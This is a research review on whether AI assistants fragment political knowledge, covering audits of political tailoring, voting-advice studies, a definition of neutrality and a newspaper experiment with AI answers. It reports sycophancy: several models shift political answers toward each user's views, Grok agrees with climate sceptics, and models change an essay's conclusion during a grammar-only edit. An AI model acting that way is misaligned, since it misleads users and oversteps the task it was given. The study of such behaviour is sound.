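The largest difference is that a feed selects what other people have written, while an assistant writes its own text. A feed can flatter someone only with posts that already exist, so it will have few for a person with an unusual combination of opinions, such as support for both gun rights and open borders. An assistant can write an agreeable answer for anyone. Its answers also lack the partisan labels that help people resist persuasion, so people may accept slanted claims that they would have rejected from a partisan channel. In an experiment that Prior describes, adding the Fox News logo to a headline made Republicans about 25 percentage points more likely to want to read the story and Democrats about ten points less likely.

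Other harms of social media depend on contact with other people, which an assistant doesn't offer. A user can't find an activist to follow for years through an assistant. She also can't see the thousands of other people who share her resentment, which is how Williams thinks social media helped populists. An assistant could only tell her about them, for example by citing a poll.

Even a perfectly balanced assistant might not bring people together. Prior notes that balanced news can polarize, because partisans accept the arguments that suit them and dismiss the rest. Private conversation might reduce this effect if Williams is right that people concede more easily to a chatbot. It might also make the effect worse, because people can stop reading when the answer turns to the other side. Researchers have begun to test such effects, including in an eight-week experiment with chatbots. That experiment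 was hardly longer than the study of X, so it could also miss slow changes in loyalty.

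## Do assistants answer politically different people differently?

The pessimists' argument depends on assistants changing their answers with the user's politics. The most careful test of this is an audit that Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, published in September 2026. The method comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different races. Timoneda presented six AI systems with invented users who differed only in their politics.

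Each user followed a script. In the abortion conversations, the user said hello, mentioned the coming election, gave an opinion over several messages and thanked the chatbot for listening. The strongly conservative user thought abortion should be "completely illegal, no exceptions", and the strongly liberal one thought it should be "legal, full stop". Others held milder views or couldn't decide, and a comparison group skipped these opening messages. No user named a party. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer.

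The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza, the last being a topic on which a company has no reason to stop its model agreeing with people. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, or 7,500 in total. The systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4, an openly available Google model separate from Gemini. On abortion, Catalonia and climate change, users later asked the systems to place them on a political scale. All six put them in the right order, so if a system treated people alike, it wasn't because it had failed to recognize their politics.

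### Why refusals count

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If an answer set out both sides without endorsing any view, they counted it as a refusal and did not score it.

Auditors usually score refusals as 5, so average scores can hide differences between systems. Suppose one system refuses everyone, another gives everyone a moderate answer, and a third answers 9 to liberals and 1 to conservatives. All three average 5, though only the third tells people what they want to hear. Scoring refusals as 5 would also hide the fact that a system answers only some users.

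Using two of the tested models as judges could introduce bias, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. The judges agreed in 93.9% of cases. A human coder who checked 700 answers agreed with them less closely (a correlation of 0.74), so small differences between systems may not be meaningful.

### What the systems answered about abortion

The systems behaved very differently on abortion, as the table shows. The last column gives the average position for the identity that got the most restrictive answers and for the one that got the most permissive.

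| System | Answers refused | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude | 92% | too few answers for most users |
| Gemma | 100% | none |

GPT shifted its answers toward the views of every kind of user. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Its answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.8, a liberal position, and it moved about as far from there for conservatives as for liberals.

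Grok accommodated only conservatives. When it took a position in conversations with strong conservatives, it nearly always favoured a complete ban. Its answers to strong liberals were slightly more restrictive than the midpoint, and it had also argued with them earlier in the conversation.

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer and some a conservative one, so Claude didn't simply agree with them. The scripts may explain part of the gap, because the conservative user ruled out all exceptions and Claude's last reply before the test question always argued for some, such as ectopic pregnancy or rape. Claude may have been reacting to the user's absolute position rather than to their conservatism, and the audit can't separate the two.

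DeepSeek and Mistral refused to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions, but by then they had already agreed with many users. DeepSeek's replies to the final statement of opinion averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. Someone who received one of those replies and then a polite refusal would probably remember the agreement.

The figures for systems that rarely answered are fragile, since the few answers they gave may not represent what they would have told everyone else. Timoneda tested this by assuming every refused answer would have contradicted the pattern as strongly as possible. Only GPT's result on abortion held under that assumption. The test is very harsh, but GPT's accommodation is the best-established finding on this topic.

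A system's behaviour on one dispute didn't predict its behaviour on another. DeepSeek mostly refused to answer questions about abortion, but it readily answered questions about Catalan independence and agreed with most users. Claude refused to answer nearly everyone who asked about Catalan independence, while Grok favoured keeping Catalonia in Spain whoever asked.

### Climate change, Nazism and pizza

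All six systems condemned Nazism, even when answering a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics the same answer as everyone else, that humans are the main cause and the threat is serious. Gemma took no position in almost half of its answers to sceptics, but agreed with the science when it did take one.

Grok was the exception. On a scale where 10 means agreement with the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. But its average also fell, to 8.4, for users who strongly accepted the science. Talking about climate politics at all seems to have made Grok less firm, so accommodating users' views explains only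 part of the drop for sceptics.

All six systems agreed with users about pizza, even Gemma, which had refused every question on abortion. After the abortion conversations, users asked about gun control, which nobody had mentioned until then, and only Grok tailored its answers to the user's position on abortion.

### How one update changed Grok

Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026. Grok 3 mostly refused to answer until the user pressed a second time, and then it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3 scored between 3.9 and 4.7 with strong liberals but still accommodated conservatives, and it was more willing than Grok 3 to answer them.

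Scoring refusals as 5 would have hidden nearly all of this, because the average for all users fell only from 5.1 to 4.7. The comparison was not preregistered and relied on one judge, but the differences are too large for those limitations to explain. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company intended the change. Auditors can no longer test Grok 3, so they could not discover the change now without the conversations Timoneda kept.

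Audits of political tailoring therefore go out of date quickly. By October, Convovo was testing Grok 4.7 for its study of midterm voting advice.

### When the user argues

*AI Pandering*, the March 2026 study that Burn-Murdoch's results seemed to contradict, found that ChatGPT and Grok shifted to the user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

The researchers had DeepSeek simulate users with five political personas, from populist right to anti-establishment left, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. They told DeepSeek to try to persuade the chatbot rather than only state a view. Each conversation ended when the simulated user decided that it had persuaded the chatbot or never would.

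Much of the 60% to 90% may reflect which claims the personas made. The mainstream conservative argued, among other things, that people wrongly confuse reasonable scepticism about vaccines with conspiracy thinking. The mainstream liberal argued that telling people to do their own research undermines scientific expertise. A chatbot could accept both claims without contradicting itself. The two users would still get different impressions, because each would find support for the part of the truth they liked. But that is a difference of emphasis, which is weaker than "convergence" suggests.

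The researchers also asked every chatbot the same factual questions afterwards, which is a better test of whether users got different facts. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a flat no to more than 85% of centrist and liberal personas, but to only 60% to 70% of the most conservative ones, according to the *AI Pandering* supplement. The remaining personas usually got a softer answer that acknowledged "concerns" but said investigators had found no evidence. Politics made almost no difference when the question was whether vaccines do more harm than good. Both chatbots nearly always answered no.

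The chatbots' recommendations varied more across personas than their factual answers did. Both chatbots suggested different news outlets to different personas. Over 90% of Grok's book recommendations to the most conservative persona were for books by conservative authors, compared with less than 4% for the most progressive one. The most progressive persona also received 98% of Grok's recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing critic of capitalism. ChatGPT gave that persona 39% of its recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants, when an even split among the five personas would be 20%. The differences in books and news matter more than those in restaurants because they shape what people read after the conversation ends.

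The researchers describe their estimates as an upper bound, because DeepSeek expresses political views more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore looked for the same tendency in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording in 7,674 political conversations from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was on average 0.32 points higher.

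This shows that real users received different vocabulary, but it is weak evidence of flattery, because an answer to a question about voter fraud will naturally contain the words "voter fraud". The link was stronger (0.42) when the researchers compared different conversations by the same user, so ChatGPT seems to have been responding to how people phrased each question, regardless of what information it had about them.

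### Memory and custom instructions

These audits mostly tested what a chatbot picks up within a single conversation. For an earlier paper, *Filter Bubbles and Affective Polarization in User-Personalized Large Language Model Outputs* (2023), Tomo Lazovich told GPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation outright, then asked it factual questions about politicians and news organisations. Left-leaning users received more positive statements about left-leaning figures, and right-leaning users about right-leaning ones. Few people introduce themselves this way, so the test is better evidence of what a model could do than of what users were likely to encounter.

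Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used a more realistic method, the ChatGPT app's own features. Using three new accounts, they gave ChatGPT Republican or Democratic opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, either by typing them into the custom instructions or by getting ChatGPT to store them in its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic persona "democracy" and "global". The answers for a user with no stated politics most resembled those for the Democratic persona set up through custom instructions.

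The test used three accounts and eight questions, so some of these differences could be chance. ChatGPT's memory was also unpredictable, so a user could hardly guess what it had saved about her. Repeating the statements ten times did not make it save any of them. It saved the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights only after eight messages of discussion, but then saved her views on guns and diversity programmes at the first mention. It saved nothing from eleven messages in which the Republican persona supported gun rights.

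Users can also write custom instructions to counter tailoring. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* describes a Tokyo office worker who thought of ChatGPT as a "buddy". He suspected that it was telling him what he wanted to hear about politics, so he told it to advise him as a neutral third party, which someone who enjoys the agreement has no reason to do.

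### Why the audits disagree

Timoneda's audit and *AI Pandering* differ partly in how much pressure they put on the chatbot. Timoneda's users stated a view and asked for an opinion, while the DeepSeek personas in *AI Pandering* kept arguing. Other research that Timoneda cites found that sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. The judging also differed, with Timoneda's audit scoring a chatbot's position on a single question and the personas in *AI Pandering* deciding for themselves whether they had won.

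The studies also tested different models. *AI Pandering* tested the older GPT-4o, and newer models may adapt their answers less to a user's politics. But GPT-5.5's answers on abortion still shifted a lot.

Timoneda's study and *AI Pandering* agree where they measured similar things. DeepSeek and Mistral echoed Timoneda's users while the users were giving their opinions, which is roughly the situation *AI Pandering* measured. The two models refused only when asked directly. Both studies found the least tailoring where the scientific evidence is strongest, apart from Grok on climate change. Similarly, Burn-Murdoch's simulated hardliners got almost no agreement that vaccines cause autism.

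Neither audit used an app with months of history with its user, so both probably understate tailoring for some people. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which stored details about a user made a chatbot more likely to mirror the user's views during long conversations. Most of the political conversations in WildChat were brief, however, so it is unclear how many people discuss politics with an assistant at such length.

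### Voting advice

When people ask how to vote, assistants also adapt to their politics, but they steer large groups to the same party. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match voters to parties. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority used 1,500 invented voter profiles and asked for the three best-matching parties.

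Chatbots giving Dutch voting advice put either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to *AP warns* (2025), an announcement by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Right-leaning profiles tended to get the PVV and left-leaning ones the alliance. Several other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came up, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

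The chatbots gave different advice to left and right but nearly identical advice within each camp, which narrowed a field of many parties to something close to two. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) quotes the authority calling this a "strong polarisation". The authority didn't think anyone had intended it and attributed it to how chatbots work.

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) found a similar pattern in Japan and offered an explanation. During the February 2026 general election, the researchers gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles that varied in gender, region and political opinion. A political opinion changed the chance that a model would recommend a particular party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by at most 7 points. Models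 were 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to voters who opposed amending the constitution than to voters who gave no opinion. That party holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, and at least two other left-wing parties also opposed amending the constitution.

The likely reason is that the Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, free online, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect text for AI companies. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When Miyazaki and Hall asked the models to sort 30 websites into news and public relations, the models correctly identified the big newspapers as news but often put the party's site in the same category.

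This explanation is plausible, but Miyazaki and Hall didn't prove it. To do so, they would have had to change what the models could read and see whether the advice changed. The profiles also made the task unnecessarily hard. There were 25 conditions, a left and a right position on each of twelve issues plus one group with no opinion, so each voter stated at most one opinion. Several parties fitted a voter who had said only that she opposed amending the constitution, and a model that always chose the same one would produce this concentration. Real voters who also mention taxes and childcare might get more varied advice.

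Although the models agreed in Japan, assistants can draw on different information elsewhere. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days before the midterms. Most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources. GPT relied heavily on government and campaign websites, and Claude mostly on news, Wikipedia and polls. Convovo found that GPT and Grok recommended opposite parties in the same election, so American voters who use different assistants could get different advice as well as different sources.

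Companies have tried to avoid this by having their assistants decline to recommend anyone. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, which discusses the Japanese study, Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional race. It wouldn't choose, but it explained the election and offered to compare the candidates with his values. Hall thinks this is better than what models did a year earlier, but he objects that the model repeats what candidates claim about themselves without checking their records. An assistant that treats campaign promises as facts will match each voter with the candidate whose promises appeal to them most, even if that candidate's record contradicts them.

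### What the companies promise

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The December 2025 version, which applied when Timoneda ran the audit, includes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, OpenAI explains that the model should give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution, and published the current one in January 2026. Both companies say they aim for political neutrality.

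OpenAI and Anthropic have also each published a test of their own models. In its October 2025 test, OpenAI used about 500 prompts in five versions that slant from one political side to the other, and graded the answers for bias. In its November 2025 test, Anthropic asked models for opposing positions on the same subject and checked whether they treated both equally. It also recorded how often models refused, and compared Claude with its competitors.

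These tests vary the question but omit most of the information a model might have about the user. A slanted question hints at the user's politics, so OpenAI's test partly covers accommodation. But both tests use single messages, and Timoneda found that much of the accommodation built up over a conversation. According to Timoneda, neither company's published policy on political answers explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

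An assistant could therefore pass both tests and still treat people unequally. GPT and Claude did this on abortion, although their makers promise neutrality. Companies have more reason to fix a partisan remark that someone can screenshot than a pattern of unequal refusals, which no one can see from a single conversation.

xAI's position is harder to pin down. Elon Musk has promised to make Grok "politically neutral", as *AI’s Political Architecture* notes, but he has also promoted it as the alternative to "woke" assistants. Timoneda's results fit the second aim better.

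### Neutrality as approval from both sides

Judging whether a company has kept a promise of neutrality is hard without agreeing on what neutrality is. Giving everyone the same answer isn't enough, because that answer could favor Republicans. Refusing to answer anyone, as Gemma did on abortion, avoids taking sides but doesn't help anybody.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose judging neutrality by asking people who disagree. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the approval of one side and s₂(x, y) the approval of the other, both between 0 and 1. They first discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap:

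y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose people who favour a carbon tax and people who oppose it rate four answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues against the tax | 0.41 | 0.75 |

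The refusal has no gap, but the rule eliminates it because both sides prefer the answer that gives each of them a paragraph. That balanced answer has the smallest gap of the remaining three, so it counts as neutral. The rule doesn't require agreement on a centre between left and right, so it could also work in a country with eight parties, although balancing eight groups would be harder.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 American disputes over values, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, and produced eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one giving each side a paragraph. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model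 wrote it.

Every issue had at least one answer that both sides rated highly. Balanced answers met this definition of neutrality more often than any other kind, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People rated balanced answers less than 10% lower than answers that argued for their own side. The ordinary replies leaned liberal for every model except Grok, whose lean varied by issue.

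That suggests partisans would tolerate a single assistant for everyone, which is encouraging for companies that want to offer one. But people still slightly preferred answers that took their own side, and training on their ratings could amplify that, so a company would have to deliberately reward balance.

Stray and colleagues' definition of neutrality is also relevant to accommodation, although they didn't design it for that. The neutral answer depends on the question and on both sides' approval, not on who is asking. An assistant that followed the definition would have to give Timoneda's strong liberal and strong conservative the same answer about abortion. It could still adjust the tone or level of detail, as Gârbacea recommends, provided that people on the other side would also approve of the result.

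The participants rated answers to strangers' questions, and it is easier to stay calm doing that than reading a balanced reply to one's own complaint. Approval was lower when the original question was politically charged, and those are the questions on which a user is most likely to want agreement. Stray and colleagues also restricted the test to disputes about values, because approval doesn't show whether a claim is true. An answer that gave each side a paragraph on whether humans are warming the planet might win approval from some sceptics, but it would be less accurate than the answer GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral already give to everybody.

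## Do people who use assistants have less information in common?

Audits like Timoneda's use invented users, so they can't show what happens when real people choose their own questions. The largest test of that is an experiment The Washington Post ran on its website in October and early November 2024, before it launched an AI search tool. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*.

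### The Washington Post experiment

The Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers to one of two groups when they first searched its site. A comparison group of 26,639 saw an ordinary ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 saw an AI answer above the list. A language model wrote the answer from articles in the Post's archive and linked to up to five of them. Both groups searched the same archive.

To compare what people read, Lee and colleagues used software that represents each article as a mixture of 58 topics, for example 60% immigration and 40% the Supreme Court. They gave each AI answer the average mixture of the articles it cited and counted the answer as one opened article. They ranked the topics by how many people in the comparison group had read about them, and defined the top quarter, 14 topics, as "shared information".

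Readers who got AI answers took in 69% more shared information, the equivalent of 1.14 articles each instead of 0.68. With AI answers, 55% of readers saw at least one article or answer mainly about a shared topic, up from 37%. Readers with AI answers also took in nearly twice as much about the other 44 topics.

Lee and colleagues measured variety with the effective number of topics. If pᵢ is the share of a person's reading that goes to topic i, then:

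effective number of topics = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Someone who divides her reading equally among four topics scores 4. If she instead gives 70% to one topic and 10% to each of the other three, she scores about 2.6, because her reading is concentrated on one topic. The average score was 4.58 in the comparison group and 5.55 among readers with AI answers.

Overlap and variety can rise together. Suppose Ana reads one article about the election and Ben reads one about baseball. They have no topics in common. Now suppose each also reads two short answers, Ana's about baseball and rents, and Ben's about the election and shipping. Each has now read about three topics, and they have two in common. But the election and baseball, which made up everything they had read before, now make up only four of the six things they have read. Something similar happened at the Post, where the 14 shared topics fell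 from about 50% to 46% of all the information people took in, even as the amount grew.

People's reading can become more varied and also overlap more because each person takes in more information. If Ana had read about rents instead of baseball, and Ben about shipping instead of the election, their reading would have been more varied, but they would have had nothing in common. Readers at the Post spent only 13% more time on the site, so gains in both variety and overlap depend on answers delivering information faster than articles do.

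### How much of the gain is real

Lee and colleagues counted every AI answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it, and these answers supplied 98% of the increase in shared information. When they counted only the articles people opened, shared topics reached a slightly smaller share of readers with AI answers (35.1%) than of the comparison group (36.9%). The effective number of topics was nearly the same in the two groups (4.61 and 4.58).

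The answers were also short, typically about 120 words compared with about 1,200 for an article, judging by the word counts. When the researchers counted an answer as half an article, the gain in shared information fell from 69% to 35%. If an answer counted for a tenth of an article, in line with its length, the gain would be about 8%. A tenth is probably too low, since a summary of five articles can contain the main facts of all of them. People also spent about 13 seconds longer on searches that came with an answer, enough to read roughly half of it at an ordinary pace. Many of them probably read at least part of the answers, but nobody tested what they remembered.

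Lee and colleagues also compared every pair of readers within each group. The average similarity of their topics, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.026 in the comparison group and 0.068 in the other group. Much of this difference came from people who would otherwise have read nothing. About 60% of the comparison group opened an article that the researchers could classify, while 89% of the other group saw an article or an answer, and any pair that included someone who had read nothing scored zero. Among pairs in which both people had read something, the figures imply a modest rise, from about 0.070 to 0.086.

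Two people can read about the same topic without learning the same facts. One might ask how many people crossed the border last month and another what a work permit costs, and both would count as having read about immigration. The experiment also ran during a presidential election, when many people wanted to know the same things. Nearly half of the gain in shared information concerned ten political topics, though the rest remained when the researchers removed those topics.

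The Post didn't disclose how its software assigned readers, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

Everyone in the experiment searched the archive of one newspaper, and Lee and colleagues report no tailoring of the answers to readers' politics. The experiment therefore tested private answers, but not political personalization or a move away from newspapers. It suggests that untailored answers drawn from a common archive need not reduce common ground, which is evidence against the view that AI answers inherently fragment the public.

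The study also compared AI answers with a list of search results, whereas pessimists worry mainly about losing the front page. People shown the list went on to browse the homepage or another section after 15.5% of searches, compared with 10.8% for people given AI answers. Browsing those pages might lead them to notice a story they hadn't looked for. Assistants outside a newspaper's site don't have a homepage for people to return to.

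*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an experiment in which people looked for live events in a catalogue. Those who had only a chat tool searched less broadly. Choosing a concert isn't like following an election, but the ordinary list of results that the Post kept below its answers may have contributed to its better result.

### One-sided questions

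When researchers choose the question, people seem to learn about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues found this in Britain, and Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found it in two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Outside an experiment, people word their own questions, and the wording affects the answers they get.

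In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people ask more slanted questions when they use a chatbot instead of a search engine. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and then write a short essay. Some used a search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the tools used the same balanced set of 47 documents about each topic.

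The researchers scored each person by the share of queries that fitted their existing view minus the share that went against it. For example, a query about the benefits of funding sanctuary cities counted as fitting a supporter's view. The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the plain chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. Chatbot users made about three and a half queries each, so the difference is roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people.

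These queries barely changed participants' attitudes in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three. But when participants then read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it, those who had used a chatbot favoured the supporting article by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for those who had used the search engine. Using a chatbot may have made people more inclined to argue their own case, even though its answers were balanced.

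One possible reason is that people type keywords into a search engine and sentences into a chat. A search for "sanctuary cities funding" doesn't take a side, while a full question often does. If this is the reason, the gap should shrink as people start typing full questions into search engines too.

Later research gives the finding only partial support. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. The first, which collected prompts from two samples of just over 500 people each, found limited evidence that people looked for agreement and none that they avoided opposing views. Bias was clearer in how participants treated the replies. They rated answers that contradicted them as the least credible, and they chose to read more arguments that agreed with them than arguments that didn't. These studies looked only at ChatGPT,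 so they don't show whether a chat is worse than a search engine. Evidence that chats are worse still comes mainly from the 115 people in the 2024 experiment.

The evidence that a query's wording matters is stronger. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, they randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Although the replies acknowledged the other side, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their views on nuclear energy, crime rates and gas prices. With Google, the gap had been nearly three times as large for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices and smaller for crime.

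Most people don't ask such blunt questions. When participants wrote their own search terms, only 17% of the terms about nuclear energy and 9% of those about crime leaned either way, and they were only weakly linked to participants' prior beliefs. The typical gap between two users is therefore probably much smaller than half a standard deviation. People who do slant their searches rarely notice. In a study of searches about food and drink, people's terms followed their prior beliefs, but only 8% said they had been trying to confirm those beliefs.

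Such gaps can arise without personalization, and Burn-Murdoch's simulation could hardly detect them, because he chose the topics his simulated users discussed. Leung and Urminsky had more success changing the tool than prompting users to correct themselves. When their own search engine and chatbot gave broader answers than the query asked for, people were more willing to change their minds.

*Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLM* (Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions of opinion, language models gave a narrower range of reasons than the documents a web search returned. People who rely on assistants might therefore know fewer arguments but have more arguments in common.

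### Which sources stand behind the answers

Even people who ask the same question may get answers based on different sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the choice of system affected the sources, summary and wording.

Some of the variation is chance. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested Reddit Answers, which summarises posts from the discussion site Reddit, by immediately repeating the same questions. For questions about large communities, two answers used identical sources in 41.8% of cases. In the rest, the median overlap was 0.26, meaning that about a quarter of the posts used in at least one answer were used in both. Two answers that each used five posts would score 0.25 if they shared two.

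Different assistants overlapped much less than this in Miyazaki and Thompson's test on the 2026 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers to one simple question about each race, so the voter's wording can't explain the difference. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly searched for the candidates' positions. Grok searched for nearly everything.

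Government websites made up about a quarter of GPT's citations and campaign sites almost a fifth, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Each model also had a news outlet that it cited most:

| Model | Most-cited news outlet |
|---|---|
| GPT | AP News |
| Claude | Yahoo |
| Gemini | PBS |
| Grok | *New York Times* |

Grok's choice of sources complicates the idea that people will divide by the assistant they choose. A conservative who picks Grok because she distrusts the established press may be reading a summary of the *New York Times*. Some models also cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any poll-averaging site.

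Assistants that cite few of the same sources can still give people many of the same facts. Yahoo republishes other organisations' reporting, including the AP's, so GPT and Claude could cite different sites for the same story. Accurate answers about a race should also name the same candidates, whatever sources they cite. But people who used different assistants probably learned different kinds of things. A voter who relied on Claude would be more likely to know who was ahead, and one who relied on GPT would be more likely to know what the candidates had promised. If they talked about the race, they might find that they had few facts in common, even if they agreed on those.

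### What people write with a model's help

People also use assistants to write, and what they write becomes part of what others read. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?". They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. About half of the 55 used it sparingly, for information or advice, and 12 refused to let it write any of the essay. The others had it write much of their essays.

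The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model, a relative increase equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 51%. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and sounded less like them, yet they were as satisfied as everyone else. People chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may be because those with no strong opinion about money and happiness had little reason to write the essay themselves.

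A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise them. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly toward support for self-driving cars, and sometimes changed the argument even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

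These were not political essays in the usual sense, and the models were small. But if models also change the conclusions of letters to newspapers or submissions to a council, the writers may seem to agree when they don't, and the council may think the town has reached a consensus. The podcasters who picked up "delve", by contrast, sounded more alike but could still disagree.

Political arguments on Reddit seem to have changed in a different way, with liberal users' comments becoming more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments on the site's largest political forum from before and after the release, scoring each by how closely its words matched those that Democrats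 and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. The average shift was large enough to move a user from the middle of their own side into its most extreme 30%.

Toxic language fell over the same period, by enough to move an average comment to about the 20th percentile of toxicity. So ideological polarization rose while hostility fell, though researchers have usually found that the two rise together.

Wang and colleagues attribute the ideological shift to sycophancy. They couldn't observe who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they answered. Liberals became more liberal when replying to other liberals and somewhat less liberal when replying to conservatives, but the first effect was much stronger. The shift was concentrated among less active users,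 whose comments showed the clearest signs of AI assistance. Even comments that seemed human-written became more civil, which might mean that politeness spread or that something else about the forum changed.

The design can't fully separate the effects of ChatGPT's release from those of other events around then, although several checks make that month's midterm elections or a site-wide trend unlikely explanations. The measure of ideology may also be unreliable, because models write longer and more formal comments, which may contain more of the phrases politicians use. A comment could therefore score as more partisan without expressing a more extreme opinion. Polite comments don't prove warmth either, since someone can have a chatbot remove the insults from a reply and still despise its reader.

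The findings on essays and comments could both be right, because the model's text may follow what it is given. The essay question was neutral, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a Reddit reply usually pastes in a post that already takes a side. If so, chatbots would make written opinion more uniform within each political camp without bringing the camps together.

### Common information that nobody knows is common

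Even if assistants give most people the same accurate facts, those facts won't become common knowledge as long as nobody can see what assistants tell other people.

The bridge protest that Marta and Jon might join shows why that matters. Suppose 60% of the town, including both of them, learns the closing date, and each will go only if the other is more likely than not to come. If the news was in a local paper that everyone knows 60% of the town reads, each can put the chance that the other has seen it at 60%, so both go. Now suppose the same 60% learned it from an assistant. Marta has no idea how many people asked. If she and Jon each guess 30%, both stay home, even though as many people know the date as when it was in the paper.

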